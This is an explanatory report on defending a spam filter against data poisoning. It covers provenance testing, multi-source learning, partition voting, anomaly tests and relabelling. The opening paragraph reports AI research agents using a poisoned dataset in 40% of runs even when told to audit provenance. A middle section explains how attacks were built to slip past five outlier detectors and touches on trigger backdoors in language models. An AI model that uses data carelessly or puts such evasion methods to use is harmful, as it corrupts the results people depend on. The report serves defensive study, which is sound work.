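An experiment with AI research agents, which find and analyse datasets on their own, suggests that checking provenance reduces the use of poisoned data but does not eliminate it. In *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026), agents given instructions for auditing provenance used a poisoned dataset in 40% of runs, about 46% less often than agents without those instructions, and explicitly flagged the poisoning in about 59% of runs. Telling agents to behave like scientists did not stop them from using the data.

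### Correct records of false labels

Every field in the example record can be accurate while the label is wrong. Account 5512 did click "not spam" at 23:04 on November 30, but the message may still be spam. An accurate record can also have a wrong label when an honest annotator misreads a message or a blocklist contains a mistake.

According to the NSA guidance, the same is true of content credentials, which are metadata cryptographically attached to a file to show its origin and edits. They help a user judge whether the content is authentic but don't show whether it is "true". Provenance records are still useful because they divide the corpus into groups that the firm can test, such as all labels from one account or one hour.

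### Training with and without each source

*Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, 2017) defines a provenance feature as a field such as a device number or a user account, and a segment as all data with the same value in that field. It tests each segment by training a model with and without it and comparing how well the two versions do. An attacker who controls one device or account poisons one segment, so the effect is easier to see than that of single points scattered through the data.

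The method assumes that the attacker cannot forge the provenance feature or compromise every source. In one of the paper's examples, a fraudster can misreport a card transaction but can't change which account it belongs to. For mail, the From line is a poor provenance feature because the sender writes it. The supplier's receiving server and the labelling account are better choices against outsiders. None of these fields helps against an intruder who can edit the supplier's records before the supplier signs them.

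If the firm has a trusted set, the procedure is:

1. Divide the untrusted data into segments by the chosen feature.
2. Train one model on all the untrusted data and another on everything except one segment.
3. Compare their accuracy on the trusted set.
4. If the model without the segment does better, flag the segment and remove it for good.
5. Repeat for the next segment, using the data that remain.

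Without a trusted set, the untrusted data have to serve for both training and evaluation:

1. Put a random half of each segment in a training set and the other half in an evaluation set.
2. Train one model on the whole training set and another without the suspect segment.
3. Compare both on the evaluation set, leaving out the suspect segment there as well.
4. If the model without the segment does better, remove the segment from both sets and go on to the next.

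(The paper's pseudocode has a slip in the final step. Taken literally, it would keep only the suspect segment in the evaluation set.)

**Why the suspect must leave the evaluation data.** Baracaldo and colleagues showed this with a simulation. They generated 200 honest points, each with a feature x drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 10. The label was 1 with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), so the true decision boundary was at x = 0. They added 10 poisoned points at x = 10 and 20 at x = 1, all with the label 0, and put half of the points in each set. (The paper gives the total as 240, but these numbers add up to 230.)

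A simple classifier trained with the poisoned source placed its boundary at 2.84. Without that source, the boundary moved to −0.20, close to the true one. But accuracy on the evaluation set fell from 82% to 78%, so the poisoned source would have passed the test. Accuracy fell because the evaluation set also contained poisoned points, at x = 1. The bad model labeled these points 0, matching their false labels, so the good model's correct label of 1 counted as a mistake. When the researchers also removed the source from the evaluation set, accuracy rose from 82% to 93%.

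The same would happen at the example firm if the attacker flipped the labels of the campaign's 500 messages in the supplier's mail. The evaluation half would contain 250 of these messages, plus 50 spam and 3 ham messages from the firm's own mail that contain the campaign's domain. A filter trained with the supplier's mail delivers the campaign and matches 253 of these 303 labels, while a filter trained without it blocks the campaign and matches only 50. If the firm removes the supplier's mail from the evaluation, the poisoned filter matches 3 of the remaining 53 labels and the clean filter matches 50.

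The researchers tested the trusted-set version on support vector machines, using data from simulated devices. Compromised devices sent only poisoned data. They compared the method with a calibrated form of Reject on Negative Impact, which tests the effect of individual data points. The table gives average accuracy in percent with no defence, with data tested by source, and with points tested individually. With two classes, 50% is no better than guessing.

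| Devices compromised | 10 points per device | 50 points per device | 70 points per device |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68 / 80 / 73 | 86 / 83 / 89 | 88 / 88 / 90 |
| 20% | 50 / 75 / 51 | 62 / 73 / 66 | 68 / 79 / 73 |
| 30% | 50 / 66 / 50 | 50 / 73 / 51 | 51 / 73 / 52 |
| 40% | 50 / 67 / 50 | 50 / 74 / 50 | 50 / 76 / 50 |
| 50% | 50 / 67 / 50 | 50 / 83 / 50 | 50 / 72 / 50 |
| 60% | 50 / 57 / 50 | 50 / 73 / 50 | 50 / 69 / 50 |
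| 70% | 50 / 50 / 50 | 50 / 56 / 50 | 50 / 60 / 50 |

If the defence had found all the poison and nothing else, accuracy would have been 77% to 90% with 10 points per device and 91% to 93% with 50 or 70. So the test by source recovered much of the lost accuracy in the middle rows, but seldom all of it. With 50 points per device and 10% compromised, it did worse than no defence, probably because it discarded honest devices.

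In a separate run with 100 points per device, the paper reports that neither method helped once half or more of the devices were compromised. The table shows some gain at 50% and 60%, so the limit isn't sharp. The methods fail because both models then learn mostly from poisoned data, and removing one of many bad devices changes little.

The size of the trusted set also mattered. With 200 poisoned points among 1,000, the test needed at least 120 trusted points to do better than no defence, and its detection was close to perfect with 280. Against a different attack, on images of handwritten 4s and 0s, the test helped a great deal with 90 trusted points and levelled off at about 150.

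Baracaldo and colleagues tested the version without a trusted set only in the small simulation, and their attacker wanted to reduce overall accuracy. The attack on the example firm's campaign is harder to detect. Only 106 of the firm's own 60,000 messages contain the campaign's domain, so a trusted set of 280 messages drawn at random from that mail has a 61% chance of containing none of them. The firm would need to draw more than 5,600 messages to expect ten from the campaign. It is less work to add ten checked messages from each recent campaign to the trusted set and compare the two filters on each campaign.

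The filter could even be more accurate overall with the poisoned delivery than without it, because the supplier's other 39,500 messages teach it about campaigns the firm has never seen. Testing smaller segments of the delivery helps. If the supplier has 20 labelling accounts, the firm can test each account's mail separately and find that only the mail labelled by account 5512 does harm.

A firm with a single supplier may do better with a variant that the researchers suggested but did not test. The firm trains a filter on part of its trusted data, retrains it with one untrusted source added, and rejects the source if accuracy on the rest of the trusted data falls. The researchers expected this variant to work better when much of the untrusted data is poisoned. The example firm could start from its own 60,000 messages, although it has not checked all of their labels.

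The trusted set has to resemble the mail that the filter will handle. *Benchmarking Robust Aggregation in Decentralized Gradient Marketplaces* (2025) studied buyers who use a small private dataset to screen sellers, some of them malicious. Accuracy fell to the level of guessing in 7 of 10 runs when the private dataset was badly skewed, in 1 of 10 when it was mildly skewed, and in none of 5 when it matched the task. The dataset's size mattered far less. A trusted set made up of the IT department's mail would be a poor test for a firm whose sales staff get most of the messages.

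The method needs one retraining per segment, while testing individual messages needs at least one per message. SpamBayes needs almost no retraining, because the firm can subtract a source's token counts from the totals. Retraining a fine-tuned language model 20 times takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate the result instead. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) describes one that predicts how a model would change if a group of data were missing.

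*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) scores a whole source by averaging the estimated influence of up to five representative documents on validation error. The paper presents the score as a supplement to retraining. A sample this small can miss poisoned messages. In a supplier's file with 500 flipped labels among 40,000, five messages picked at random would include a flipped one only about 6% of the time.

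### Comparing labels on the same campaign

The firm can also compare the labels directly, without training a model. In its own mail, 100 of the 106 messages with the campaign's domain (94%) are labeled spam. In the supplier's file after the attack, none of the 500 messages with that domain are labeled spam.

To see whether chance could explain a gap like this, the firm can divide it by its standard error, a measure of how much such gaps vary at random. If p is the spam share in both sources together and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of messages,

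`z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))`

Here p = 100/606, so z is about 24, which rules out chance. But the firm would run the same comparison on perhaps 50,000 tokens, and about 2,300 of them would exceed z = 2 by chance alone. A cut-off of z = 5 would remove nearly all of those.

Harmless differences can also exceed the threshold. Before the attack, all 500 of the supplier's messages were spam, and the six copies that staff forwarded caused a gap between 94% and 100%, which gives a z of 5.3. The firm should therefore also require a gap of, say, more than 30 percentage points.

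| Supplier's labels flipped | Spam share in supplier's mail | Gap to the firm's own mail | Domain's score after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 6 points | 0.99 |
| 100 | 80% | 14 points | 0.83 |
| 300 | 40% | 54 points | 0.50 |
| 500 | 0% | 94 points | 0.17 |

An attacker who knows the rule could flip about 179 labels and stay just below 30 points. The domain would then score about 0.70, which still counts as evidence of spam.

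A flagged domain is only a reason to read some of the messages, because the labels might differ legitimately if the supplier's customers subscribed to a newsletter that the example firm's staff never asked for. If 20 messages picked from the 500 all look like the advertisement the firm knows, the firm should reject those labels and find out from the supplier who set them.

The firm can compare labels only for mail that both sources contain, so it can't check a campaign it has never seen this way. Earlier deliveries from the same supplier can partly make up for this. For example, a domain whose messages were all spam in October and all ham in November is worth checking. The NSA guidance suggests that abrupt changes point to an attack and slow ones to ordinary drift, although a patient attacker could change a few labels each month. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*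 (2026), from a US research programme on hidden triggers in AI models, also calls for ways to detect when an outsider has hijacked a trusted source, which vetting the supplier once would miss.

### When two suppliers are one source

A second supplier would give the firm another set of labels to compare. The NSA guidance recommends looking for this kind of agreement between sources of web data. For example, a developer might trust a caption only if it appears with the same image on many different websites, because an attacker would have to poison them all.

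Agreement between sources is evidence only if the sources are independent. Baracaldo and colleagues assumed that they were, and left sources that work together for later research. Spam datasets often share an origin. For example, the TREC corpus and other public sets both include Enron mail. If one vendor repackages TREC and another repackages a different Enron set, the same ham can appear in both, and an error in the original labels would look like agreement.

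The firm can measure overlap in four steps:

1. Strip headers, markup, digits and punctuation from each message, and convert the rest to lower case.
2. Hash the results and count the messages whose hashes appear in both corpora.
3. Split each remaining message into overlapping runs of five words. Divide the number of runs that two messages share by the number that occur in either, and treat them as copies if the result exceeds 0.8.
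4. Divide the number of copied messages by the size of the smaller corpus.

Exact hashes of the raw files would miss many copies. One version of the SpamAssassin corpus on Hugging Face converts the text to a common character set and rearranges its parts, so every file differs from the original. The NSA guidance lists fuzzy matching, hashing and clustering as ways to find near-duplicates. Comparing every message in one corpus of 40,000 with every message in another takes 1.6 billion comparisons, but MinHash reduces that number. If a program hashes the word runs in two messages with a randomly chosen hash function, the probability that the two smallest hashes match equals the ratio in step 3. The program can therefore find the smallest hash in each message under a few dozen such functions and fully compare only the pairs whose smallest hashes mostly match.

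The overlap is divided by the size of the smaller corpus because dividing by the combined total can hide how much of a supplier's data is duplicated. Suppose a second supplier offers 10,000 ham messages, and 8,000 of them are also among the first supplier's 20,000. The overlap is only 36% of the 22,000 distinct messages, but it is 80% of the second supplier's ham, so the firm would be paying for 2,000 new messages.

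The firm should measure overlap in ham separately from overlap in spam, because the same spam campaigns reach everyone. Unrelated companies also share some newsletters, so comparing the firm's own ham with the supplier's shows how much overlap is normal. Shared labelling mistakes are a strong clue that two corpora have a common source. For example, a corpus that still has SpamAssassin's one known mislabelled ham message among its spam probably descends from an older copy of the SpamAssassin corpus.

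Two corpora can also share no messages and still depend on each other. If both vendors label mail with the same blocklist, an attacker who gets a domain removed from it can get that domain's messages labeled as ham in both corpora. The overlap test would miss this, but the method field in the provenance records would show the shared blocklist.

### How much several sources can guarantee

*On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) examines when a learner can succeed although some of its sources are corrupt. It starts from an older result about a single dataset. If an attacker can alter a share α of the data, then in some cases no algorithm has more than an even chance of getting its error below 2α, however much data it has. At the example firm's poisoning rate of 0.5%, that limit is 1%.

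They proved that a learner can do better if the data arrive in separate sources and fewer than half are corrupt. It compares every pair of sources using a distance called discrepancy:

`d(S_i, S_j) = max over h of | error of h on S_i − error of h on S_j |`

Here h ranges over all the filters the learner could produce. Two sources are far apart if some filter does well on one and badly on the other. The learner keeps a source if it is close enough to at least half of the others, and trains on everything it keeps. Any source it keeps must then be close to at least one honest source, so including it does limited damage. The researchers also proved that merging all the sources and training on the result, as the example firm does, is not robust. When one source in three is corrupt, merging in some cases has more than a 1 in 20 chance of leaving an error above 6%.

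The example firm has only two sources, its own mail and the supplier's, so one corrupt source makes up half of them. The firm needs a third independent source for the theorem to apply. The theorem also assumes that all honest sources draw from the same kind of mail, which is unlikely for two companies in different industries.

Adding more sources is no substitute for more mail from each. For k honest sources with m messages each, the extra error shrinks roughly as

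`1/√(k × m) + α/√m`

where α is now the share of corrupt sources. The second term depends only on m. *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy* (2026) deals with a related problem, estimating how often each of a fixed set of symbols occurs when an attacker has corrupted a share η of the batches. Its target error is no smaller than η × √(log(1/η) / m). If a tenth of the batches are corrupt, that is about 1.5% with 100 samples per batch and 0.15% with 10,000, no matter how many batches there are.

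**With a trusted set.** A firm that has checked some mail itself can manage with fewer honest sources. Charikar and Steinhardt (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, showed in theory that a small verified dataset can make it possible to learn from a much larger one that is mostly bad. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, turned a similar idea into a procedure that gives each source a weight α_i. The weights add up to 1 and minimise

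`Σ α_i × d(S_i, S_T) + λ × √(Σ α_i² / m_i)`

S_T is the trusted set and m_i is the number of messages from source i. The first part favours sources that resemble the trusted set, and the second favours using many sources. A very large λ amounts to merging all the sources, while λ = 0 puts all the weight on the closest one. The learner picks λ by testing on the trusted set.

The method had an error rate of 28.9% on reviews of 957 products, using 100 trusted reviews of the product in question, compared with 30.1% for training on the trusted reviews alone and 31.2% for training on all the reviews merged together. In tests on animal pictures with 59 outside sources, it kept working when more than half were corrupt, unlike methods that take the median of separate models. When all 59 were corrupt, it did as well as training on the trusted set alone.

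Neither method would detect the attack on the example firm's campaign. Flipping 500 of the supplier's 40,000 labels can change any filter's error rate on that mail by at most 1.25 percentage points, and ordinary differences between the two companies' mail probably have a larger effect. Moderately lowering the supplier's weight wouldn't be enough either, because its weight per message would have to fall to about an eighth of the firm's own before the campaign's domain scored above 0.6 again. These methods protect the filter's average accuracy against a bad supplier, but the firm still needs the comparison by campaign.

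### Training separate filters and letting them vote

Other methods guarantee individual verdicts. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed the most widely used one:

1. Compute a hash of each message and its label, and use it to assign the message to one of k partitions.
2. Train a separate filter on each partition.
3. Classify new mail by majority vote of the k filters.

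The hash depends only on the message and its label, so adding or deleting one message changes one partition and at most one vote. Each changed vote takes one from the winner and gives one to the loser, which narrows the gap by two. The verdict therefore cannot change as long as the attacker adds or deletes no more than

`r = ⌊(winner's votes − loser's votes − t) / 2⌋`

messages. The brackets mean rounding down, and t is 1 if a tie would go to the losing label and 0 otherwise. Suppose the example firm trains 1,000 filters on about 100 messages each and lets ties count as ham. If 900 vote spam and 100 vote ham, the verdict holds against 399 added or deleted messages.

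A flipped label counts as two changes, because it deletes one labelled message and adds another, so the guarantee covers 199 flips. Levine and Feizi also have a version for attackers who can change only labels. It ignores labels when it assigns messages to partitions, so each flip counts as one change. It also lets every filter learn from the whole corpus with the labels removed.

In tests on images of handwritten digits, at least half of the test images were safe from more than 500 insertions or deletions, and from more than 600 label flips, about 1% of the labels. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of photographs, at least half were safe from 9 insertions or deletions, and from more than 300 label flips.

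The guarantee does not require the firm to start with a clean corpus. Ghitu and Wicker (2026) point out in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* that the calculation uses the votes of filters trained on whatever data arrived. If the attacker changed no more than r messages, the clean corpus would have produced the same verdict. That verdict may still be wrong, since the guarantee covers only tampering.

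Even a unanimous spam vote of 1,000 filters is guaranteed to withstand at most 499 changes to the training data, and an intruder at the supplier can make 40,000. Partitioning the data also leaves each filter with less to learn from. The campaign has 606 messages, so about 545 of the 1,000 filters would train on none of them and would have to judge its mail by other words.

In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) found that far fewer partitions can be enough. The simple guarantee assumes that a single flip can change any filter's vote. They instead calculate how many flips it would take to change each filter's vote, then find the fewest flips an attacker needs to win the overall vote. On CIFAR-10, 10 partitions with this calculation withstood up to 26.5% more flips in the median than 1,000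 partitions with the simple guarantee. Their exact calculation applies to an idealised, infinitely wide neural network, and they use looser estimates for real ones.

The example firm can do the same calculation by hand for SpamBayes. With ten partitions, each filter sees about 60 of the campaign's spam messages. If a message's only telling tokens are three from the campaign's template, a filter changes its verdict to ham after 45 flips. Because ties go to ham, the attacker has to change the verdicts of five filters, which takes 225 flips. The simple rule would guarantee the verdict against only 4 flips.

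A single SpamBayes filter trained on the whole corpus delivers the same message only after about 440 flips. Voting lowers the number of flips needed because the attacker has to fool only half of the filters and can concentrate the flips on those.

Triggers are different because their effect depends mainly on the number of planted messages that one model learns from. If a neural filter needs 250, an attacker would have to plant 250 in each of five partitions, or 1,250 in all. Ghitu and Wicker found that voting cut the success rate of practical attacks that planted triggers in language models from between 40% and 48% to below 6%. They could also guarantee that changes to 0.5% of the training data would not affect certain tool calls by an AI agent. Training takes little extra computation because each model sees only a small part of the data, but every model has to process every message, and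 they describe the resulting delay as an unsolved problem.

**Voting by source.** A guarantee that holds only up to a certain number of poisoned messages fails if one source can poison as many as it likes. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) make this point in *FLCert* about federated learning, in which many devices train a model together without sharing their data. They sort contributors into groups, train one model per group and take a vote, so the limit applies to the number of corrupt contributors instead of messages. In a test with 1,000 contributors, 100 of them malicious, sorted into 500 groups, 81% of handwritten digits were guaranteed to get the right label whatever the malicious contributors did.

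With ties going to ham, a firm that trained one filter per source would get these guarantees:

| Independent sources | Vote for spam | Corrupt sources the verdict withstands |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 to 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 to 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 to 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 to 0 | 2 |

The example firm could try to get more sources by counting each of the supplier's labelling accounts as a separate source. That would protect it against a few dishonest labellers, provided one person cannot open many accounts. But an intruder who can write to the supplier's database controls all the accounts, so the firm again has only two sources.

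## Testing the labels and messages for anomalies

Training with and without a source, voting by source and comparing campaigns all work best with several independent sources. The example firm has one supplier, so it also needs tests on the delivery itself. Most of these tests need only the file, the firm's current filter and a few hours of reading. The firm should run them before training. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) notes that victims may notice flipped labels only through abnormal test errors, after they have used the computing time.

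### The share of spam

The simplest test is to count the labels. The supplier's file normally contains 20,000 spam messages out of 40,000. If each message were an independent draw, chance alone would move the share by a standard error of

`SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n)`

With p = 0.5 and n = 40,000, that is 0.25 percentage points.

| Tampering with the supplier's labels | Spam in the file | Spam share | Change in binomial standard errors | Change if deliveries usually differ by 2 points |
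|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 500 from spam to ham | 19,500 | 48.75% | 5 | 0.6 |
| 3,000 from spam to ham | 17,000 | 42.5% | 30 | 3.8 |
| 500 each way | 20,000 | 50% | 0 | 0 |

By the binomial formula, a drop of five standard errors almost never happens by chance, but the formula assumes that messages are independent draws, and spam arrives in campaigns. If the supplier catches one extra campaign of 1,000 messages, the spam share rises to 51.2% (21,000 of 41,000 messages) without any tampering. The firm should therefore compare the change with how much the share has varied between past deliveries. If the standard deviation of those shares is 2 points, the 500 flips are well within normal variation, and only the 3,000 flips stand out.

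An attacker who wants one spam campaign delivered has no reason to flip 3,000 labels. In Dahme's test on vehicle sounds, flipping 0.5% of the labels had the full effect, and flipping 1% or 2% added nothing.

The firm should also ask how the supplier arrives at a 50% share of spam. If the supplier labels its mail and then selects 20,000 messages of each kind, any number of labels can be flipped before the selection without changing that share. Flips made afterwards are easy to see. For example, flipping 500 spam labels leaves 19,500 spam messages in a file that should contain 20,000.

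### Shares within smaller groups

The same 500 flipped labels make a bigger difference in a smaller group of messages. Suppose the delivery contains the same number of messages from each of twelve months, and half the mail in each month and language is spam. The whole campaign arrived in November and is in German, the language of 2,000 of the supplier's messages.

| Group | Messages | Spam share before | Spam share after 500 flips |
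|---|---|---|---|
| Whole supplier file | 40,000 | 50% | 48.75% |
| November | 3,333 | 50% | 35% |
| German | 2,000 | 50% | 25% |
| Messages with the campaign's domain | 500 | 100% | 0% |

The monthly test resembles an older defence, described by Koh and colleagues, that uses the time when each item entered the training set. That defence assumes that, over a long enough period, an attack shows up only in short stretches, so an intruder who added poisoned items slowly throughout the period could get around it.

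More groups also mean more false alarms. With 12 months, 10 languages and 300 frequent sender domains, a cut-off of three standard deviations would flag about one group by chance, even if the shares followed a normal distribution. Real shares have more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts, so the firm should expect several false alarms.

The campaign's domain shows the largest change, but the firm needs an earlier delivery or its own mail for comparison to see it. The poisoned file alone shows 500 ham messages and no spam from the domain, as it would for a popular newsletter.

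An attacker can restore the monthly and language shares by relabeling 500 German ham messages from November as spam. This doubles the number of false labels, and the new ones are on ordinary business mail, which the firm's current filter classifies reliably.

### Near-copies with opposite labels

Messages in a campaign come from a template, so near-copies should normally have the same label. The firm can find near-copies within one file by comparing runs of five words, the same method it uses to measure overlap between two suppliers. It then lists every group of near-copies that contains both labels.

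If the intruder relabels 300 of the campaign's 500 spam messages as ham, the group contains 200 spam and 300 ham messages and goes to the top of the list. If the intruder relabels all 500, the supplier's labels for the group all agree, and they conflict only with the 100 spam messages in the firm's own mail. So this test works best against an attacker who relabels part of a campaign to keep the totals steady.

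The test can also find some triggers, such as the quotation that Roychoudhury and Veldanda added to real spam. A 100-word message has 96 runs of five words, and a 15-word quotation adds 15 more. The altered message then shares 96 of its 111 runs, or 86%, with its unaltered copies, so the test would flag it if some of those copies still had a spam label. A 40-word message would share only 71%, so the test would miss it.

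Some conflicts are innocent, such as when recipients report a newsletter they forgot they had signed up for. So someone has to read a few messages from each group before the firm rejects any labels.

### Disagreement with the current filter

The firm can use its existing filter, which was not trained on the new delivery, to score all 40,000 messages and list those whose score and label clearly disagree. These are messages labeled ham that score above 0.9 and messages labeled spam that score 0.15 or less.

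A filter trained only on the firm's own mail would catch the campaign whose labels were flipped. It gives the campaign's domain a spam score of 0.94. If two other words from the template score the same, a campaign message scores 0.99, and all 500 ham labels conflict with the filter's scores.

Poisoned messages will not be the only ones whose labels the filter disagrees with. Suppose it normally disagrees with 2% of the supplier's 40,000 labels, or 800 messages, and an attack raises this to 1,300. Sorting the disagreements by shared domain, labelling account or date would show that 500 of them concern one campaign.

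The test works only if the current filter was trained on good data. If the same intruder also poisoned the last three deliveries, the filter may have learned the false labels, and its predictions will then match them. The test also cannot evaluate messages from a campaign that the firm has never seen.

The firm must use the filter as it was before the delivery. A filter trained on the poisoned corpus gives the campaign's messages a score of 0.06, so it would find nothing wrong with their ham labels. (Comparing the old filter's verdicts with the new one's is a useful test too, but it has to wait until after training.)

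### Reading a random sample

A person who reads the messages can catch poisoning that no statistic was designed for. If a share r of the messages is poisoned, the chance that a random sample of n includes at least one of them is

`1 − (1 − r)^n`

The poisoning rate is a share of the whole corpus, but if the firm suspects the supplier's mail, it only needs to read the supplier's file, where the poisoned share is higher. At a rate of 0.5%, the 500 poisoned messages make up 1.25% of that file. At 3%, there are 3,000, or 7.5% of the file.

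| Messages read | 0.5% rate, sample from whole corpus | 0.5% rate, sample from supplier's file | 3% rate, sample from whole corpus | 3% rate, sample from supplier's file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22% | 47% | 78% | 98% |
| 100 | 39% | 72% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 200 | 63% | 92% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 78% | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 600 | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

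For a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned message, a random sample needs about 3/r messages, where r is the fraction poisoned. That is 600 messages at a rate of 0.5% and 100 at 3%. If the firm is mainly worried about spam labeled as ham, it can sample only the supplier's ham. If 500 of the 20,500 ham messages are poisoned, reading 100 gives a 92% chance of finding one. Sampling only ham would miss an attack that plants messages labeled as spam to make the filter block legitimate mail.

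A wrong label may be an honest mistake rather than an attack. If 1% of the supplier's labels are honest mistakes, a sample of 300 that contains four poisoned messages will also contain about three honest errors. Honest errors are usually scattered, whereas the poisoned messages have something in common. Four wrong labels on the same campaign, from the same account, are therefore a good reason to pull out every message like them.

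The reader should label each message before seeing the supplier's label, since it is easy to accept a label that is already there. At 30 seconds a message, 300 messages take two and a half hours. The firm can then add them to its trusted set.

### What five automatic detectors assume

Reading 40,000 messages for every delivery is impractical, so researchers have built detectors that score every message and discard the most unusual ones. Koh and colleagues studied five common detectors. A list of word counts, x, represents each message, and the centre of a class, μ, is the average of all the lists with that label.

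| Detector | What it measures | What it assumes about poison |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to class centre | The distance from x to the centre of its labelled class | It looks unlike the rest of its class, in any direction |
| Distance along the line between centres | How far x lies from its own centre in the direction that runs from ham to spam | Only differences that bear on the label matter |
| Training loss | How badly a filter trained on the whole corpus fits the message's label | The filter fits honest messages better than poisoned ones |
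| Low-rank structure | The part of x left over after removing the main patterns in the data | Honest mail varies in a small number of ways, and poison does not follow them |
| Nearest neighbours | The distance from x to its fifth-nearest message | Honest messages have company and poisoned ones are isolated |

The campaign with 500 flipped labels shows how these assumptions can fail. Its 606 messages are near-copies of each other, so none is isolated. The low-rank score ignores labels, so flipping a message's label does not change its score.

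The training-loss detector does harm by flagging correct labels. A filter trained on the whole poisoned corpus classifies the campaign as ham, so its worst-fitting labels are the correct spam labels on the 100 campaign messages in the firm's own mail. If the firm discards the worst-fitting 5% of each class, the 2,475 spam messages it removes will probably include those 100.

The distance along the line between the spam and ham centres has the best chance of catching mislabelled spam, because a typical spam message labelled as ham lies near the spam centre. This test still misses spam that reads like business mail.

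### How an attack got past all five

Koh and colleagues built attacks to evade these detectors and tested them on the Enron spam data with the same linear model as in their label-flipping test. The model misclassified 3% of the test messages when trained on clean mail. The attacker then added about 124 poisoned messages, equal to 3% of the training set. The defender ran one of the detectors, discarded the most suspicious 5% of each class and trained on the rest. The researchers repeated this with each detector and judged the attack by its result against the detector that limited the damage most.

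The best attack raised the spam filter's error from 3% to 24%. Another version, with a poisoning rate of 1%, raised it to 13%. When the model had to classify film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, a 3% poisoning rate raised its error from 12% to 29%.

The attack works because the attacker places the poisoned messages together and keeps each of them inside the detectors' limits.

Poisoned messages are harder to detect when they are clustered. The nearest-neighbour detector rates a message that is far from all honest mail as normal if it has a few poisoned copies beside it. A cluster also shifts the main patterns of the data towards itself, which lowers its low-rank score. Fitting many similar messages reduces the total training loss more than fitting one outlier, so the loss on clustered messages tends to be low too.

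Clustering the poisoned messages does not weaken the attack, as the researchers proved for linear support vector machines and a related model, logistic regression. If the detector's limits form a convex shape and stay fixed, an attacker who uses copies of only two poisoned messages, one with each label, can produce any filter that many different ones could. Since exact copies are easy to remove, the attacker adds a little random variation.

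Copies do not get past the two detectors based on class centres, because 3% poison hardly moves a centre. For the same reason, the attacker can calculate the detectors' limits in advance and search for the messages that do the most damage without crossing them.

To get past the training-loss detector, the attacker first picks the faulty filter they want the firm to end up with. They train this filter on clean mail plus copies of test messages with flipped labels, then look for messages that it fits well. If the attack succeeds, the firm's filter ends up close to the faulty one, so the poisoned messages have a low loss.

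Three of the detectors reduced the damage. Without a check on each message's distance from its class centre, an attacker could plant messages extreme enough to change the filter arbitrarily. The checks on distance along the line between the centres and on training loss each lowered the error by a few percentage points. The other two detectors made almost no difference to the attack's success.

A follow-up study suggests that email is an unusually easy target. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023), Suya, Zhang and colleagues repeated the best-known attacks on several datasets without any detectors. They criticised earlier tests, including those by Koh and colleagues, because some of the poisoned points were not valid inputs. With 3% poisoning, the error on the Enron email data rose by more than 30 percentage points, compared with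 less than 4 for some pairs of handwritten digits. Their theory attributes the difference to how well separated the two classes are, how much each varies, and how extreme the attacker's planted examples can be. Koh and colleagues' attack added 21 points with detectors in place, which suggests that detectors are worth having, although the two experiments differ. The theory also suggests capping the length of messages in the corpus to limit how extreme the planted examples can be.

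Koh and colleagues doubt that a better outlier detector would solve the problem. Even if the detector modeled natural data perfectly, an attacker could still shift the averages with individually plausible examples.

Koh and colleagues considered only automatic defences, so their poisoned data had to look plausible only to a program. They note that a poisoned list of word counts might not correspond to any grammatical sentence. A person reading 100 random messages from a corpus that was 3% poisoned in this way would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one poisoned message, and would probably find it suspicious.

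### What the attacker has to know

The attacker in these experiments had advantages that an intruder at the supplier would not have.

| | Attacker in the Enron experiment | Intruder at the example firm's supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Clean training data | All of it | The supplier's 40% |
| Test mail | All of it | None, though the intruder can choose which messages to target |
| Type of filter and its settings | Exact | A guess, easier if the firm uses an open-source filter with default settings |
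| Detectors and cut-offs | The attack targeted all five | A guess |
| Power over the data | Can add 3% | Can add, change or delete anything in the supplier's file |

The missing 60% of the corpus may not protect the firm much. The class centres depend on averages over tens of thousands of messages, so the intruder can estimate them from the supplier's file if the two companies' mail is similar.

Koh and colleagues also tested attackers who guessed wrong about the filter. They varied how strongly training holds down the word weights, from a tenth to ten times what the attacker expected. At the lowest strength, with the class-centre detector running, the error caused by one attack fell below 10%, while another still caused 22%. When the defender trained with a quick single pass through the data or a different loss function, the attacks still worked against four of the detectors, but the training-loss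 detector now removed much of the damage. A firm therefore gains something by keeping its training settings private if it also uses that detector.

An intruder with a single target needs less knowledge. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025), Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues considered an attacker who can only flip labels and knows that the victim uses a linear model, but not how the victim trains it. Their program estimates the smallest number of flips that would let some linear model fit all the resulting labels and still give the attacker's chosen verdict on one item. For one handwritten 0, changing two labels among thousands was enough for a model to classify it as a 4. On the most fragile of 15 public datasets, the estimate averaged about 3% of the labels. A real training run may produce a different model, so these flips might not change the verdict in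 practice. The firm could run the same calculation on a few important messages, such as an invoice from its largest supplier of parts, to see which verdicts could change if very few labels were flipped.

### Relabelling messages to match their neighbours

Instead of discarding suspicious messages, a firm can correct their labels. Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, proposed a simple rule:

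1. For each message, find the k most similar messages in the training set.
2. Find the most common label among them, and the share of the k messages that have it.
3. If the share is at least η, a threshold between 0.5 and 1, give the message that label. Otherwise leave it alone.
4. Repeat until no labels change, if desired.

The rule assumes that a damaging flip mislabels a message far from the boundary between spam and legitimate mail, where nearly all its neighbours are correctly labelled and so have the opposite label.

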